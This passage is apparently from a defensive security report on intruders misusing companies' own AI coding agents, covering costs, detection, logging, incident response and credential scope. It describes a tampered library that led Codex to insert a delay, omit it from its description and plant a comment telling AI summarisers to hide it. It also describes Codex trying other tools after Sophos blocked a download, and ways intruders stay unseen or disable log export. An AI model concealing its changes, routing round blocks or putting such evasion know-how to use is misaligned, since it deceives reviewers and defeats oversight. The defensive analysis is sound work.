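The large bills show what access is worth to someone who resells it in bulk, but an intruder on one laptop needs far less. If searching the machine and a few connected systems took 200 calls to the model, it would cost about $400 at full rates, using the price per call in the Jet Night case. A month of Jet Night's own service would cost $60. Neither sum would matter to somebody who expects to steal a customer database. Free computing is a good reason to copy the agent's credentials and leave, but it gives an intruder little extra reason to use the agent where it is.

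The two uses also conflict. A sudden bill for $100,000 makes a company investigate its accounts, which may well uncover the foothold. Jet Night has announced several outages, which Google thinks probably happened when victims discovered the break-ins and cancelled the keys. An intruder who wants to stay for months would do better to leave the AI account alone or use it about as much as the developer does.

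In one incident that Help Net Security describes, the attacker also searched the company's data warehouse for passwords and took steps linked to data theft.

A company can lose money this way even if it has no coding agent and doesn't use AI at all. In several of Mandiant's cases, intruders used stolen credentials to turn on AI services that had been switched off in the victim's cloud account. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* describes a group that Google tracks as UNC6993, which tried to create more keys and enable more services inside victims' accounts and quickly ran up more than $100,000 in charges.

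### The objection that the machine is already compromised

Security engineers usually reply to such warnings that an intruder who can act as the user can already do whatever the user can, so a program that does the same things adds no new weakness. Hand concedes much of this, since the agent has to run the same commands, read the same files and call the same systems as an attacker working manually. A defender looking for theft of cloud credentials still looks for something reading the file that holds them, whether that is a person or an agent.

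He answers that the objection is about what an intruder can do, while the agent changes how much time and skill it takes. Both points can be true. If a job that took an expert a day now takes a beginner an hour, the list of possible attacks is the same, but more people can carry them out and each can attempt more. Nobody has yet tested whether this happens with resident agents.

The objection also assumes that the account and the agent can reach the same things, which is false when a connected tool uses a shared login. But a conventional internal program with the same login would create the same problem, so the problem comes more from how the company set up the connection than from the language model.

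An intruder who reads a credential file through the agent leaves the same traces as one who reads it another way, except that a different program opened the file. Security software often takes the program into account, and a credential file opened by an unknown program looks more suspicious than the same file opened by the company's coding agent. Using the agent may therefore help the intruder. But it also leaves a written account of what they were after, which typing commands does not.

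### The exchange between NVIDIA and OpenAI

OpenAI raised a version of this objection in 2025. On 1 July, NVIDIA reported to OpenAI that a tampered software library could write instructions for Codex and get it to slip a five-minute delay into a program. On 24 July, OpenAI asked what risk the attack added to that of an ordinary compromised library, and whether reviewers would see the change in the *diff*, the list of altered lines they check before accepting new code. NVIDIA replied four days later that AI-assisted attacks can adapt and that people reviewing diffs by hand will miss things.

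On 19 August OpenAI judged the added risk insignificant, citing compromised libraries and existing services for calling AI models. It planned no changes. NVIDIA called this a fair assessment, since the attack starts with malicious code already running.

OpenAI was right about the test as NVIDIA built it, because a hostile library meant to slow a program down could add a five-minute pause itself. OpenAI also mentioned existing AI services, which a hostile library could call over the internet if it needed a model's judgement. This point fits the test less well because the agent had no internet access. The library probably could not have reached an outside model while the agent worked, which left Codex as the only model available to it.

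NVIDIA's point about adaptation is plausible, but its test doesn't show it, because the planted instructions specified the same delay for every program. An attacker could presumably write broader instructions and let the agent choose a change that suited each project, which would be hard to do with ordinary malicious code. Testing this would have made NVIDIA's case much stronger.

Codex left the delay out of its description and added a code comment asking any AI tool that summarised the change not to mention the delay. A person who read the diff would have seen the comment, and it would have looked very odd. The answer to OpenAI's question about the diff therefore depends on how carefully people read diffs, and NVIDIA expects human review to fall behind as agents write more of the code.

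Another difference is that a change the agent makes becomes part of the organisation's own source code and stays there after someone removes the library and the instruction file. Neither company's position fully settles this difference.

### What the agent costs the intruder

An intruder who relies on the agent gives up some control. They can't know in advance which step it will refuse, and they have to check its results for false leads.

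Using the agent creates a session record, a drawback that malware and typed commands don't share to the same degree, and the intruder may not be able to delete every copy.

Okta says that some providers detect stolen accounts, log the affected users out and remove their payment cards. According to LB.ua, some sellers of stolen access promise a free replacement if the provider blocks the account, which suggests that blocking happens often enough to worry buyers. An intruder on one laptop has no such guarantee. If the provider closes the developer's account, the agent stops working, and the developer will probably ask why.

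At least one group appears to have avoided leaving records with an AI company. Google suspects that UNC6508, a China-linked espionage group, has been running its own AI models inside cloud systems it had broken into. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) reports that this used the victims' computing power and reduced outside monitoring. Techzine adds that the models were open ones, which anybody can download and run without a provider. This is a single group, and Google only suspects its involvement, but it has targeted military and medical research, so it is probably careful.

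An intruder can also bring their own agent instead of using the victim's. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes an attacker, probably after money, who broke into an organisation's cloud systems and then built a group of agents from a coding chatbot, a prompt and prepared instructions. The agents compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours and dealt with their own technical problems.

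ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約* relays a case from Mandiant in which another attacker entered a company's cloud account with an access token that a developer had accidentally exposed. The attacker switched on Google's AI service for businesses, built a system that could search the company's own data, and obtained more computing power for it at the company's expense. This takes much more work than opening an agent that is already there, and it needs broad permissions in the cloud account, which a developer's laptop may not provide.

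An intruder who brings their own agent controls its model and instructions, but the agent is easier to notice. Google's researchers found that current attack frameworks "trade stealth for velocity", as Help Net Security reports, and leave traffic and code that make them easier to catch. One of them, ARTEX, was conspicuous enough for the FBI to issue an alert about it on 13 November. The organisation's own agent gives the intruder less control but is harder to detect.

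### A worked example

An example with invented figures shows how these considerations conflict. Suppose the data an intruder wants is worth 100 units to them.

Expected gain = chance of success × chance of staying unseen × value − cost

"Success" means getting the data if nobody interferes. "Staying unseen" means defenders notice nothing until the data has been taken. The formula assumes that an intruder noticed before then gets nothing. The cost covers tools, preparation and time.

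Malware succeeds 60% of the time, goes undetected half the time and costs 10 units. If an undetected success is worth 100 units, the expected gain from malware is 0.6 × 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 20. The agent succeeds 50% of the time, because it sometimes refuses or makes mistakes, but it goes undetected 70% of the time and costs 4 units. Its expected gain is 0.5 × 0.7 × 100 − 4 = 31, so the intruder chooses the agent.

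If the company improves its logging of what agents do, and the agent's chance of staying unseen falls from 0.7 to 0.4, the expected gain from using the agent falls to 16 and malware becomes the intruder's better option. Even imperfect logging can have this effect, because with the other figures unchanged, the intruder prefers malware as soon as the agent's chance of staying unseen drops below 0.48.

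| Choice (invented figures) | Chance of success | Chance of staying unseen | Cost | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | 0.6 | 0.5 | 10 | 20 |
| Resident agent | 0.5 | 0.7 | 4 | 31 |
| Resident agent, better logging | 0.5 | 0.4 | 4 | 16 |
| Commands typed by an experienced intruder | 0.6 | 0.7 | 10 | 32 |
| Commands typed by a beginner | 0.2 | 0.7 | 10 | 4 |

Logging cuts what the intruder can expect from using the agent from 31 to 16, but the intruder then switches to malware and still expects 20. The company's improvement is therefore 11 units rather than 15. To bring the figure down further, the company also has to make malware less rewarding, which means maintaining its existing endpoint detection.

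The last two rows address the "already compromised" objection. The objection is nearly right for the experienced intruder, who does about as well by hand as with the agent. The beginner, however, goes from 4 by hand to 31 with the agent. The example favours the beginner by assuming that both do equally well with the agent, but a large gap would remain even if the beginner's figure were a good deal lower.

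The agent's lower cost matters most when there is less to steal. With these figures, malware is profitable only if the data is worth more than about 33 units, while the agent is profitable from about 11. If a small firm's data is worth 25 units, an intruder would expect to lose money using malware but make a small profit using the agent. Better logging would raise the agent's threshold to 20 units, and this firm would still be a target, but only barely.

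The example so far assumes the same prize for every method. If the agent can also query a customer database that the developer's account can't open, the prize is larger only when the intruder uses the agent. Even with better logging, the agent becomes a better choice than malware again once that larger prize is worth more than 120 units. One badly chosen connection could therefore undo the benefit of the logging.

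An intruder can try both methods. If the company has not yet improved its logging, an intruder who starts with the agent has a 35% chance of failing unnoticed and can then turn to malware. If the failed attempt does no harm to the second one, the expected gain for the pair is 31 + 0.35 × 20 = 38, which is higher than for any single method in the table. Real intrusions often combine the two, although in most known cases the malware came first.

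### Which intruders would choose the agent?

The agent best suits a beginner, particularly one who has bought or stolen a login and knows nothing about the company. The ideal target is a developer who uses an agent every day, has turned off most permission prompts and has connected it to several internal systems. Ideally, the company also leaves the session records on the laptop. An experienced intruder in a hurry might use the agent there too, to get a description of an unfamiliar project before continuing by hand.

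Spies who expect to stay for a year have less reason to use the agent. They have the skill to work with ordinary system tools, and using the agent would leave a record at an AI company, a risk they can't remove. They would probably still use it to reach a connected tool that holds what they came for, if they had no other way in.

Malware remains the better choice for criminals who steal credentials from thousands of machines at once. They want the same search to run unattended on every machine, but agents vary in which model they use, what they are allowed to do and whether anyone has signed in. Malware that checks a fixed list of likely places is cruder but much more predictable. It can still start an agent where it finds one, as the Nx stealer did, since trying takes almost no extra effort.

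Attackers who encrypt a company's files for ransom need software that runs on hundreds of computers within a short time, and an agent on one laptop can't do that. The agent could help them earlier, while they are mapping the network and looking for an administrator's password. An intruder who only wants to sell AI access can copy the API key without using the agent, and the company may not notice until it gets the bill.

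## Can defenders tell an intruder's use of the agent from a developer's?

Defenders sometimes can, but seldom from a single action. An intruder who gives tasks to the coding agent on a developer's laptop uses the developer's program, account and network connections. The differences lie in the circumstances, such as a session that began over a remote connection, or one that opened a password store the project did not need. Defenders need records from several places to notice these differences, and the most detailed record is on the machine the intruder controls.

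### What endpoint detection sees

When an agent runs a command, it usually starts a *shell*, which interprets the command and starts any other programs it needs. Endpoint detection software records each program that starts, along with the time, the account and the *parent process* (the program that started it). Sysdig captured a session in which an agent went through its loop five times in ten seconds. Each time, it opened a new shell that ran one command and closed. The operating system logged 64 program starts during the session, while the developer saw one reply.

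An analyst who follows such a chain of processes upwards arrives at Claude Code or Cursor. The maker's digital signature is valid because nobody has altered the program, and the program runs under the developer's account. The analyst cannot tell from the signature or the account who typed the request.

Developers' legitimate use of agents also triggers security alerts. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* covers one week in June 2026 on customers' Windows machines. Rules against credential theft accounted for 56.2% of the agent actions its software blocked, counted by machine. Many of these blocks came from a popular add-on that lets an agent operate a browser and decrypts saved browser data to do it. In another case, Codex tried to install Python from the official website. When Sophos blocked the first Windows tool it used for the download, Codex tried variations and then a second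 tool, which Sophos also blocked. Changing methods after a block used to be a good sign of a live attacker. Sophos counted only the sessions that set off a rule, so its figures don't give a false-alarm rate.

*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) describes a deeper problem with rules about behaviour, in its work on agents that staff run without approval. It calls two programs *behavioural twins* if they start the same kinds of program and connect in the same pattern, and differ only in what they are or which service they talk to. For example, an agent that calls a model and runs commands is the twin of an automation script that calls some other web service and runs the same commands. A detector that looks only at behaviour has to flag both or neither.

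The researchers tested this on one workstation with 12 synthetic agents, 3 other AI components and 9 harmless workloads. Two simple behavioural rules flagged every harmless twin. The researchers' own detector, which also checks which remote service a program is talking to, flagged no twins and found every agent in most of its five runs. They say the test is too small to rank detectors.

Checking the identity of the program and the remote service it uses works against an agent the company never approved, including one an attacker brings. It doesn't help when an intruder uses the company's own agent, because both the program and the service are approved. The intruder's session then looks the same as the developer's in identity and behaviour, so defenders have to look at what the person asked for, where they connected from and whether the work fits the developer's job.

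### Where the evidence is, and who can change it

Endpoint detection software normally sends its log of process history to a server as events happen, so an intruder can't easily change what has already left the laptop. Research on detection often assumes that such logs are reliable. *ProvAgent* (2026), a study of attackers who imitate normal behaviour, for example, assumes that nobody can tamper with the operating system's audit logs after collection. That is reasonable for the copy on the server, but an intruder with administrator rights may be able to stop the collection. The study's method also needs a short period of innocent activity to learn what is normal, so if an intruder is already there, it could treat the intruder's activity as normal.

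Process history can have gaps even when nobody tampers with it. In the July case that Elastic left unresolved, its software had not captured the command that started one of the tunnel programs, so the analysts reconstructed it from typical use. Canale and Soulis' Windows detector missed agents running inside WSL 2, a Linux environment that many developers use on Windows laptops.

Session records are the only source on the laptop that contains the requests made to the agent. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, examined OpenClaw by comparing disk images taken before and after each action. They found that its session transcripts were the richest evidence on the disk, containing the user's messages, the tool calls and their results. OpenClaw also keeps a log, and if a tool call appears there but not in the transcript, someone may have edited the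 transcript. However, OpenClaw deletes log files older than 24 hours when it starts. Deleting a session only renames its file, so investigators may be able to recover a session that an intruder deleted.

The transcript has other limits as evidence. OpenClaw can hand part of a job to a helper agent, and its instructions appear in the helper's transcript as user messages, though no person typed them. Any model reasoning in the transcript may be only a summary returned by the provider. Running the same request again may produce different steps, so investigators can't test their account of events that way. OpenClaw is a personal assistant and other agents store their records differently, but the last two limits come from the models and should apply to coding agents too.

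Some agents can send a running log to a server the company chooses. According to Spencer Niemi of Elastic, each event from Claude Code includes the user's identity, a session number and the event's place in the sequence. Elastic's documentation lists tool runs, permission decisions, connected tools and hooks among the events. Claude Code exports nothing unless someone turns the feature on, and even then it leaves out the text of requests and the details of tool calls by default. A company that turns on the export but keeps the other defaults would learn that the agent ran a command and that somebody approved it, but not what the command was for.

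An intruder with the developer's rights might switch the export off or send it elsewhere. Central settings make this harder. Anthropic says that on machines with these settings, Claude Code may discard export addresses and credentials that the developer has set. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends comparing the events a program sent with those that arrived, since a difference may mean tampering or loss. A gap in the events' sequence numbers would reveal a difference, as would endpoint detection showing the agent running on a laptop while the log server receives nothing from it.

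Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* describes a service, in beta for Enterprise customers, that lets a security team retrieve transcripts of Claude Code sessions from Anthropic's servers. If an intruder edited the transcript on a developer's laptop, it would no longer match Anthropic's copy. Anthropic describes every session as attributable to an individual user, but in practice this means an account, so a session run by an intruder on the developer's account would be attributed to the developer.

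Session transcripts also have gaps. Customers who have agreed with Anthropic that it will keep no data can't retrieve them, and for organisations set up for American health-privacy rules, Anthropic stores session content for only 30 days. A company therefore has to choose between a provider that keeps little data and one that can help reconstruct a break-in. Transcripts also don't necessarily cover everything else a key can be used for, such as writing to the storage that Darktrace used as a channel.

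The company's sign-in system, its cloud provider and services such as GitHub keep their own logs, which an intruder on a developer's laptop normally can't alter or delete. These logs are especially useful after an intruder has copied a token, because they may show a familiar account connecting from an unfamiliar network. Reconstructing an intrusion from them is still hard. Elastic Security Labs' *Threat Command* summarises an intrusion in which an attack server run by AI spent 16 days in four Amazon cloud accounts, using eight identities. Six detection rules each caught only part of it. At one point the server made 56 requests in 141 milliseconds, faster than any person could type. But a developer's own agent can also send requests quickly, so speed alone would not distinguish an intruder using an agent from a developer using one.

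A shared repository keeps a history of changes to the agent's standing instructions. For instruction files stored only on the laptop, Kramer's toolkit for studying agents' files includes queries that security teams can use to find the files and watch for access. Knowing which program wrote a file doesn't reliably show whether an intruder changed it. Elastic saw a general-purpose system utility write to Claude Code's saved memory, which could mean tampering, but the agent may have used that utility to update its own notes. Gruber and Hilgert could rebuild earlier versions of a file from the agent's transcript if the agent had made the edits, but edits made outside the agent don't appear there.

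| Source | What it shows | Who holds it | Could an intruder on the laptop alter it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process history | Programs, their parents, files and connections | The security team, after the laptop sends it | Not the copy already sent, but administrator rights may allow the intruder to stop collection |
| Session records | Requests, tool calls and results | The developer's account on the laptop | Yes |
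| Exported logs | Tool runs, approvals, connected tools, session times | The company's log server | Not events already sent, but the intruder may stop the export |
| Provider's logs | Account activity and sometimes full transcripts | The model provider | Much harder than altering the local copy |
| Identity and cloud logs | Sign-ins, tokens and requests to outside systems | The sign-in system and each outside service | Not without administrator rights there |
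| Changes to instructions | The altered text, and often the time and account | The code host, or the laptop for local files | Local files yes, shared history rarely |

### Why an accurate detector can still be useless

Suppose, for illustration, that a company has 1,000 developers who each run 20 agent sessions a day, and an intruder runs one session every 100 days. In 100 days the company has about two million sessions, one of them malicious. A detector that catches 90% of malicious sessions and wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones would produce about 20,000 false alarms in that time and, on average, 0.9 true ones.

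The company would get 200 false alarms a day. If an analyst needs ten minutes for each, it would need a little over four people who do nothing else. They would see about 22,000 false alarms for every true one, and would very likely stop reading carefully before it came. Asking the developers to confirm their sessions wouldn't work either, because each developer would get a query every five days.

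The company could add a second signal that catches 80% of malicious sessions and wrongly flags 0.5% of innocent ones, and raise an alarm only when both signals fire. If the signals are independent, false alarms fall to 100, or one a day, which one person can check in a morning. The expected number of true alarms falls to 0.72, and the chance of missing the intruder's session rises from 10% to 28%.

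The result of that calculation depends mostly on the two signals being independent, which is hard to achieve. A developer who is moving a project to a new server may open credential files, download unfamiliar programs and send a lot of data in one afternoon. If 20% of the sessions that wrongly trigger the first signal also trigger the second, the false alarms rise from 100 to 4,000. Two signals drawn from different records, such as a sign-in log and a process history, are more likely to be independent than two rules about commands.

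The assumed rate of attack also matters. If an intruder runs one such session every ten years instead of every 100 days, the company checks about 3,650 false alarms for a 72% chance of catching it. Elastic's two cases across its customers in six months suggest that an average company's rate could be low.

Defenders may therefore do better with a signal that misses more malicious sessions but raises fewer false alarms. A rule that catches only half of malicious sessions but fires in one innocent session out of 50,000 would give 40 false alarms and an average of 0.5 true ones in 100 days. That is 80 false alarms for each true one, compared with about 139 for the pair above. An intruder may also need more than one session. If each of four sessions independently had a 50% chance of setting off the rule, at least one would do so 94% of the time.

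### Signals worth having

Detection rules raise fewer false alarms when they look for events that developers' own sessions almost never produce. Before relying on a rule, a company can run it silently for a month and count how often it matches.

An agent reading a store of credentials may be a useful sign of an intruder, but only if the store is unrelated to the agent's task. Sophos' figures show that ordinary agent work often involves credentials, and Elastic notes that Claude Code's documented behaviour includes reading its own login from the Mac's password store. A useful rule would exclude the agent's own login and known browser tools, then look for mismatches, such as a session about a web page's layout that opens the files for the company's cloud account. Defenders need the text of the request to judge the task, but the exported logs omit it by default.

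An agent session that starts while someone is controlling the machine remotely also deserves attention, particularly if they are using remote management software that the company doesn't use. In Elastic's Windows case, the attacker connected remotely and then worked through Claude Code. This signal is of little use at a company whose developers routinely connect to powerful office machines from home, unless defenders can use the sign-in log to tell the developers' usual connections from new ones.

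Sophos also says it would not expect a coding agent to set a program to start automatically. It blocked Cursor from doing this on one Windows machine, although the file's name suggested an ordinary application and Sophos couldn't confirm the purpose. Elastic recommends keeping alerts for this behaviour, for tunnels and for passwords sent to temporary addresses at high severity, even when a trusted agent started the process. It treats the number of programs an agent starts as background information for interpreting a more serious event.

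The address an agent downloads from is often more revealing than the download itself. Field Effect, a security company, caught the AMOS credential stealer when a Cursor agent on a Mac downloaded and ran a file from an untrusted source. Researchers had already linked that source's address to fake guides for fixing Claude Code. Codex's attempts to fetch Python looked much the same on the laptop, but the address was python.org.

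Decoys are cheap, and the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, suggests planting them throughout a network because a fast automated intruder will trigger one that a careful person would avoid. But a developer's agent may also open a decoy password file while searching a project for something else. The company should therefore raise the alarm when somebody tries to log in with the decoy password, which has no innocent use.

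Some signals that look suspicious are too common in normal use to identify an intruder. Many developers turn off permission prompts, which were also off in the session in Elastic's July case, and most agents work faster than a person could.

When an alarm looks serious, the quickest check may be to phone the developer and ask whether they ran the session. A call or a face-to-face conversation is safer than a message, which an intruder on the laptop could answer. This is practical only when alarms are rare. At one alarm a day, each of the 1,000 developers would hear from the security team about once every three years.

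### What to do when an intruder has used the agent

The public guidance is new and mostly concerns agents that attackers have tricked, or that have done harm on their own. AI Investigations (2026), a version 0.1 playbook, advises responders to cancel the agent's credentials at the outside services first, and to suspend the agent's process instead of ending it. Suspending it keeps the conversation in the machine's memory, where investigators can copy it. An intruder who has access to the laptop can carry on without the agent, so the security team should also cut off the laptop's network access, except for the connection needed to collect evidence.

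To preserve the records, the playbook ranks evidence by how quickly it disappears, starting with live session state, then the machine's memory, local files, the provider's logs and the records of connected tools. It also tells responders not to ask the agent why it acted as it did, because the answer will contaminate the record. For the same reason, they shouldn't restart the agent to look around. On a machine with OpenClaw, a restart could delete the log that would expose a tampered transcript.

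The copies need protection because they may contain credentials. Khan and K S (2026), in *Soei*, found strings that looked like credentials in 16 of 45 real coding-agent sessions. Responders should restrict access to the copies and treat any working credential in them as stolen, since the intruder could read the same files.

The other difficulty is the volume of records. Those 45 sessions contained 102,233 records, or about 2,270 each. A developer who ran 100 sessions of that length in a week would leave more than 200,000. A file that the agent wrote in one session may also matter in another much later, outside the hours around the alarm where investigators naturally start. Khan and K S found that when one session reused files or other products from another, the gap was more than ten minutes in 95.5% of cases. Linking sessions that fell within ten minutes of each other recovered only 6 of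 the 24 pairs that they could link by content. It is better to trace the files the intruder's session touched than to search by time.

The developer's password is only one of the credentials that defenders need to cancel. Silverfort, an identity security company, found that the credentials Claude Code stores on a Mac include those for its connected tools, and that an attacker can use them from another machine. Defenders therefore need to cancel the agent's sign-in and each connected tool's credentials separately, at the service that issued each one. Kramer adds that a *refresh token*, which a program uses to get new access tokens, may keep working after the current access token has expired.

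The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre similarly suggests responding to suspected abuse of an agent's tools by disabling the tools or making them read-only, replacing the credentials used for their connections and requiring approval for high-impact actions. The approval has to come from someone the intruder doesn't control, as with permission prompts.

Companies have to judge how widely to cancel access. GitHub lets its larger customers withdraw one user's authorisations or lock down the whole enterprise, but it reserves the lockdown for major incidents because it breaks automated work. An incident involving one laptop and one account usually calls for the narrower step. If twenty developers' agents share a login, either step will interrupt all of them.

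Cancelling stolen credentials quickly helps, but it may still be too late. According to Help Net Security, attackers in the 27 infostealer cases in Elastic's report logged in with stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after infection. Responders should check what each credential was used for between its theft and cancellation, and look for new tokens or accounts the intruder created in that time.

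The same attacker can also get the new credentials. seunghyeonlab's *Claude Code Security Flaw* (2026), a blog post based on reporting by GovInfoSecurity, describes a published demonstration in which an attacker who had compromised a Claude Code session could resume the attack after the victim replaced the tokens. This evidence is second-hand, but the company should still rebuild the laptop and restore the agent's settings from a known good copy before the developer signs in again.

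In every repository the compromised account could change, responders should compare the agent's instructions, hooks and saved settings with the versions that predate the earliest possible break-in. They also need a list of colleagues who fetched an altered version, because the intruder's instructions may have run on their machines. Automated code-review agents load these files too. In the hackerbot-claw campaign, according to Pillar Security, the attacker replaced the instructions in a repository where Claude Code reviewed proposed changes. Claude Code detected and refused the new instructions within 82 seconds.

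The attacker's own agent broke in, but the campaign later used coding agents that were already installed. It published a malicious VS Code extension that started whichever of several coding agents it found, with few restrictions, and prompted them to collect access keys. Responders who have restored the instruction files should therefore also check the editor's extensions, then read the code that the agent changed while the intruder had access.

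Some cases will stay unresolved, as Elastic's July case did. Gruber and Hilgert suggest sorting each action by whether the user asked for it directly, the agent inferred it from a vague request, the agent began it unprompted, or nobody can tell. Even if every action could be sorted, that would not show who the user was. If the developer doesn't recognise the session and the logs don't show who ran it, the company should treat the credentials as stolen. Replacing one developer's tokens usually takes a few hours, while wrongly trusting the session could leave an intruder with access.

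## How should an organisation decide what its agents may reach?

An organisation can check whether each control it relies on would still work if an intruder were at the keyboard. Permission prompts would not, and neither would other controls that rely on an honest developer to step in.

Whether a control stops an intruder usually depends on where it runs and who can change it. If a program on the laptop enforces a rule from a settings file that the developer can edit, the intruder can edit it too. A rule that GitHub or the company's database enforces on its own servers applies no matter who is typing. Many developers have administrator rights on their own machines, so a company should check who has them before it relies on laptop settings that only an administrator can change.

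### Sorting the common controls

| Control | Does it hold against an intruder at the keyboard? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Permission prompts | No | The intruder answers them |
| Allow-lists in the developer's own settings | No | The intruder can edit the list |
| Centrally managed settings | Only if the intruder lacks administrator rights | They restrict the agent, and the intruder can still work without it |
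| Sandbox on the laptop | Rarely | The intruder can run the same command outside it |
| Sandbox on a company server | Yes, for whatever exists only inside it | The intruder can use what the sandbox offers and no more |
| Network limits | Yes, if a company gateway enforces them | Approved addresses stay open |
| Separate agent identity | Not by itself | The intruder directs the real agent, which has the real identity |
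| Short-lived credentials | Partly | Copies expire, but an intruder who is still present can get new ones |
| Approval by a second person or device | Yes, if the outside system insists on it | The intruder controls neither |

An *allow-list* names the commands, tools or addresses that an agent may use. A company can set one centrally, in a file that only an administrator can change, so that it still applies when an intruder is instructing the agent. But the list restricts only that agent, so a central rule against reading the developer's cloud credentials achieves little if the intruder can use an ordinary terminal to open the file that contains them.

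Sandboxes that run on the laptop have the same weakness. *Names Are Not Objects* (2026) describes *ZTAC*, a confinement design that shows how much work a good sandbox takes. A compromised agent can get past a check on file names alone by creating a link with a harmless name that leads to a protected file. ZTAC therefore finds out which file a name really leads to before it decides whether to allow access, checks again when a program uses the file, and applies the same rules to every program the agent starts. In the author's tests, it contained 72 of 74 attacks and all ten replayed incidents. That is strong protection against an agent that has gone wrong, but an intruder with the developer's account doesn't have to go through the agent.

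A sandbox can do more on a company server than on a laptop. If the only copy of a database password is inside the server's sandbox, an intruder on the laptop can't steal it and can reach the database only through the agent, within the limits the company has set on the server. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on 20 August 2026 that recommends robust sandboxes for higher-risk agents, with network connections denied by default where possible. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the centre also told organisations not to rely only on safeguards built into the model or the agent's own software, and warned that agents may find weaknesses in the controls around them.

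Network limits work only if all of the laptop's traffic has to pass through a gateway. A rule on the office network has no effect when a developer at home connects straight to the internet. Even a good gateway reduces the number of ways to send data out but can't block them all, because the agent still has to reach its provider and the code host. In a laboratory test, Darktrace sent stolen data out through the provider's own address.

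Approval by a second device has a weakness too. An intruder working remotely can't touch a physical security key, but the developer may touch it out of habit when it flashes, thinking their own work caused the request. A device that shows what is being approved is safer, as is approval by a colleague who can see the proposed change.

A control that fails the test may still be worth having against planted instructions, such as Tenet Security's false error reports. But a company should not count it as protection once an intruder has the account.

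### What the agent adds to the account

For deciding what an agent may reach, the most useful quantity is its added reach, which can be written as a subtraction:

Added reach = everything the agent can reach − everything the user account can reach without the agent

If an agent can reach only what the developer's account can already reach, it gives an intruder speed and know-how but no new access. Removing the agent would then slow the intruder down without protecting any particular system. If the agent can reach more, an intruder can use it to get into systems that the developer's account could not open. The company can usually remove that extra access without changing the developer's own.

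In an invented example, a developer's account can reach 40 code repositories and 3 projects in the company's ticket tracker. The coding agent on the developer's laptop connects to the tracker with a token that the whole department shares, which can reach 60 projects, including the developer's 3. The developer can also give jobs to a second agent that runs in the cloud. That agent changes code through a *service account*, which belongs to a program instead of a person. This account can write to 200 repositories, including the developer's 40.

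| | Developer's account alone | Through the agents | Added reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket projects | 3 | 60 | 57 |
| Repositories | 40 | 200 | 160 |

An intruder on this laptop gains access to 57 projects and 160 repositories that would not appear in a review of the developer's own permissions. The developer may not know about them either, having only asked the agents about their own work.

The company now replaces the shared ticket token with one that carries the developer's own rights, so the agent reaches 3 projects and the added reach there is zero. It also restricts each cloud agent job to the repository the job concerns. If that repository is one of the developer's 40, the added reach in repositories is also zero.

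The second change has a gap, because the person who starts a job chooses the repository. If the cloud service accepts jobs on any of the 200 repositories from any developer, an intruder can start a job on each of the 160 repositories that the developer's account could not open. At five minutes each, one after another, the jobs would take more than 13 hours and leave 160 entries in the service's log. That is an improvement, but the added reach is still 160 repositories. The service has to check that the person starting the job could reach the repository without the agent.

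That check amounts to a general rule:

What the agent may do in a job = what its own account allows, and the developer's account allows, and the job needs

Anything that meets all three conditions is already within the developer's rights, so the agent gives no added reach. A company may reasonably want an agent to do something its developers can't, such as restarting a shared test server. It then knows exactly which added reach it has accepted and can require approval for it.

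### Counting it properly

Calculating the added reach requires comparing the lists of projects, because the totals don't show how many overlap. If the ticket token had covered only one of the developer's 3 projects, the added reach would be 59 projects, not 57.

An organisation should count read and write access separately. Suppose a developer can read 40 repositories but change only 25 of them, and a cloud agent can write to 200, including those 25. The agent adds write access to 175 repositories. Subtracting all 40 from the 200 would give only 160, missing 15 repositories where an intruder could plant code.

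If a shared token is stored in a file on the laptop, anyone with the developer's account can read the file and use the token without the agent. Taken literally, the formula then gives an added reach of zero, because the developer's account already reaches all 60 projects. It makes more sense to count a token as part of the agent's reach if the company issued it for the agent, because removing the agent would remove the token too.

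The count is also a minimum, because systems contain keys to other systems. A repository may have automated steps that build and release the software, and an intruder who can change the repository may be able to change those steps and use their credentials. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, warns in its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* about agents that run inside such pipelines, for example to review proposed changes. These agents may have access to secrets belonging to the whole organisation, so anyone who can submit a change that one of them reads may influence a program with far more access than they have. A company that counts 160 added repositories should therefore ask which of them can release software to customers, because one such repository may matter more than the other 159.

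A company needs more than an agent's settings file to list what the agent can reach. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the NCSC wants organisations to count API keys, OAuth grants, SSH keys and logged-in sessions as part of an agent's "blast radius", meaning the damage it could do. The services that accept these credentials can show what each one permits, which people often misremember. OWASP says that a compromised agent running with a developer's full permissions has the same blast radius as a compromised developer workstation. This is right if the agent has no accounts of its own, but the agents in the example do, so their blast radius is larger.

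### Whose identity should the agent use?

Since 1988, security engineers have used the term *confused deputy* for a program with more rights than the person directing it, who can get it to do things they couldn't do themselves. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, released on 1 May 2026, applies the term to AI agents. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote this guidance with the American agencies CISA and NSA and the national cyber security centres of the UK, Canada and New Zealand.

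One of the agencies' invented scenarios closely resembles an intruder using an organisation's own agent. A company gives an agent wide permission to change files so that it can install security updates on every device. A malicious insider who is not in the privileged IT group asks it to install an update and clear the firewall's logs. The agent does both, because its own permissions allow it and nothing checks the permissions of the person asking. A filter that looks for instructions in outside documents would not have caught this, because the request came directly from a user.

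The agencies recommend giving each agent a distinct identity with its own keys, so that systems can recognise and limit it. Logs then separate the agent's actions from the developer's, and a security team can cancel the agent's access without locking the developer out. The agencies also recommend keeping a register of approved agents and refusing access to any others. This works against an attacker who brings their own agent, because the company's systems won't accept it.

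But a separate identity does not stop an intruder who uses the company's own agent. The agencies suggest that an agent should prove cryptographically that it is running the expected, unmodified code, and authenticate afresh before every privileged action. An intruder who gives tasks to the agent on a developer's laptop would pass both checks, because the agent is genuine and unchanged. A separate identity can even give the intruder more access, if an administrator grants it one broad set of rights for everyone who uses the agent. In the example, the access to 160 repositories came from the cloud agent's own identity.

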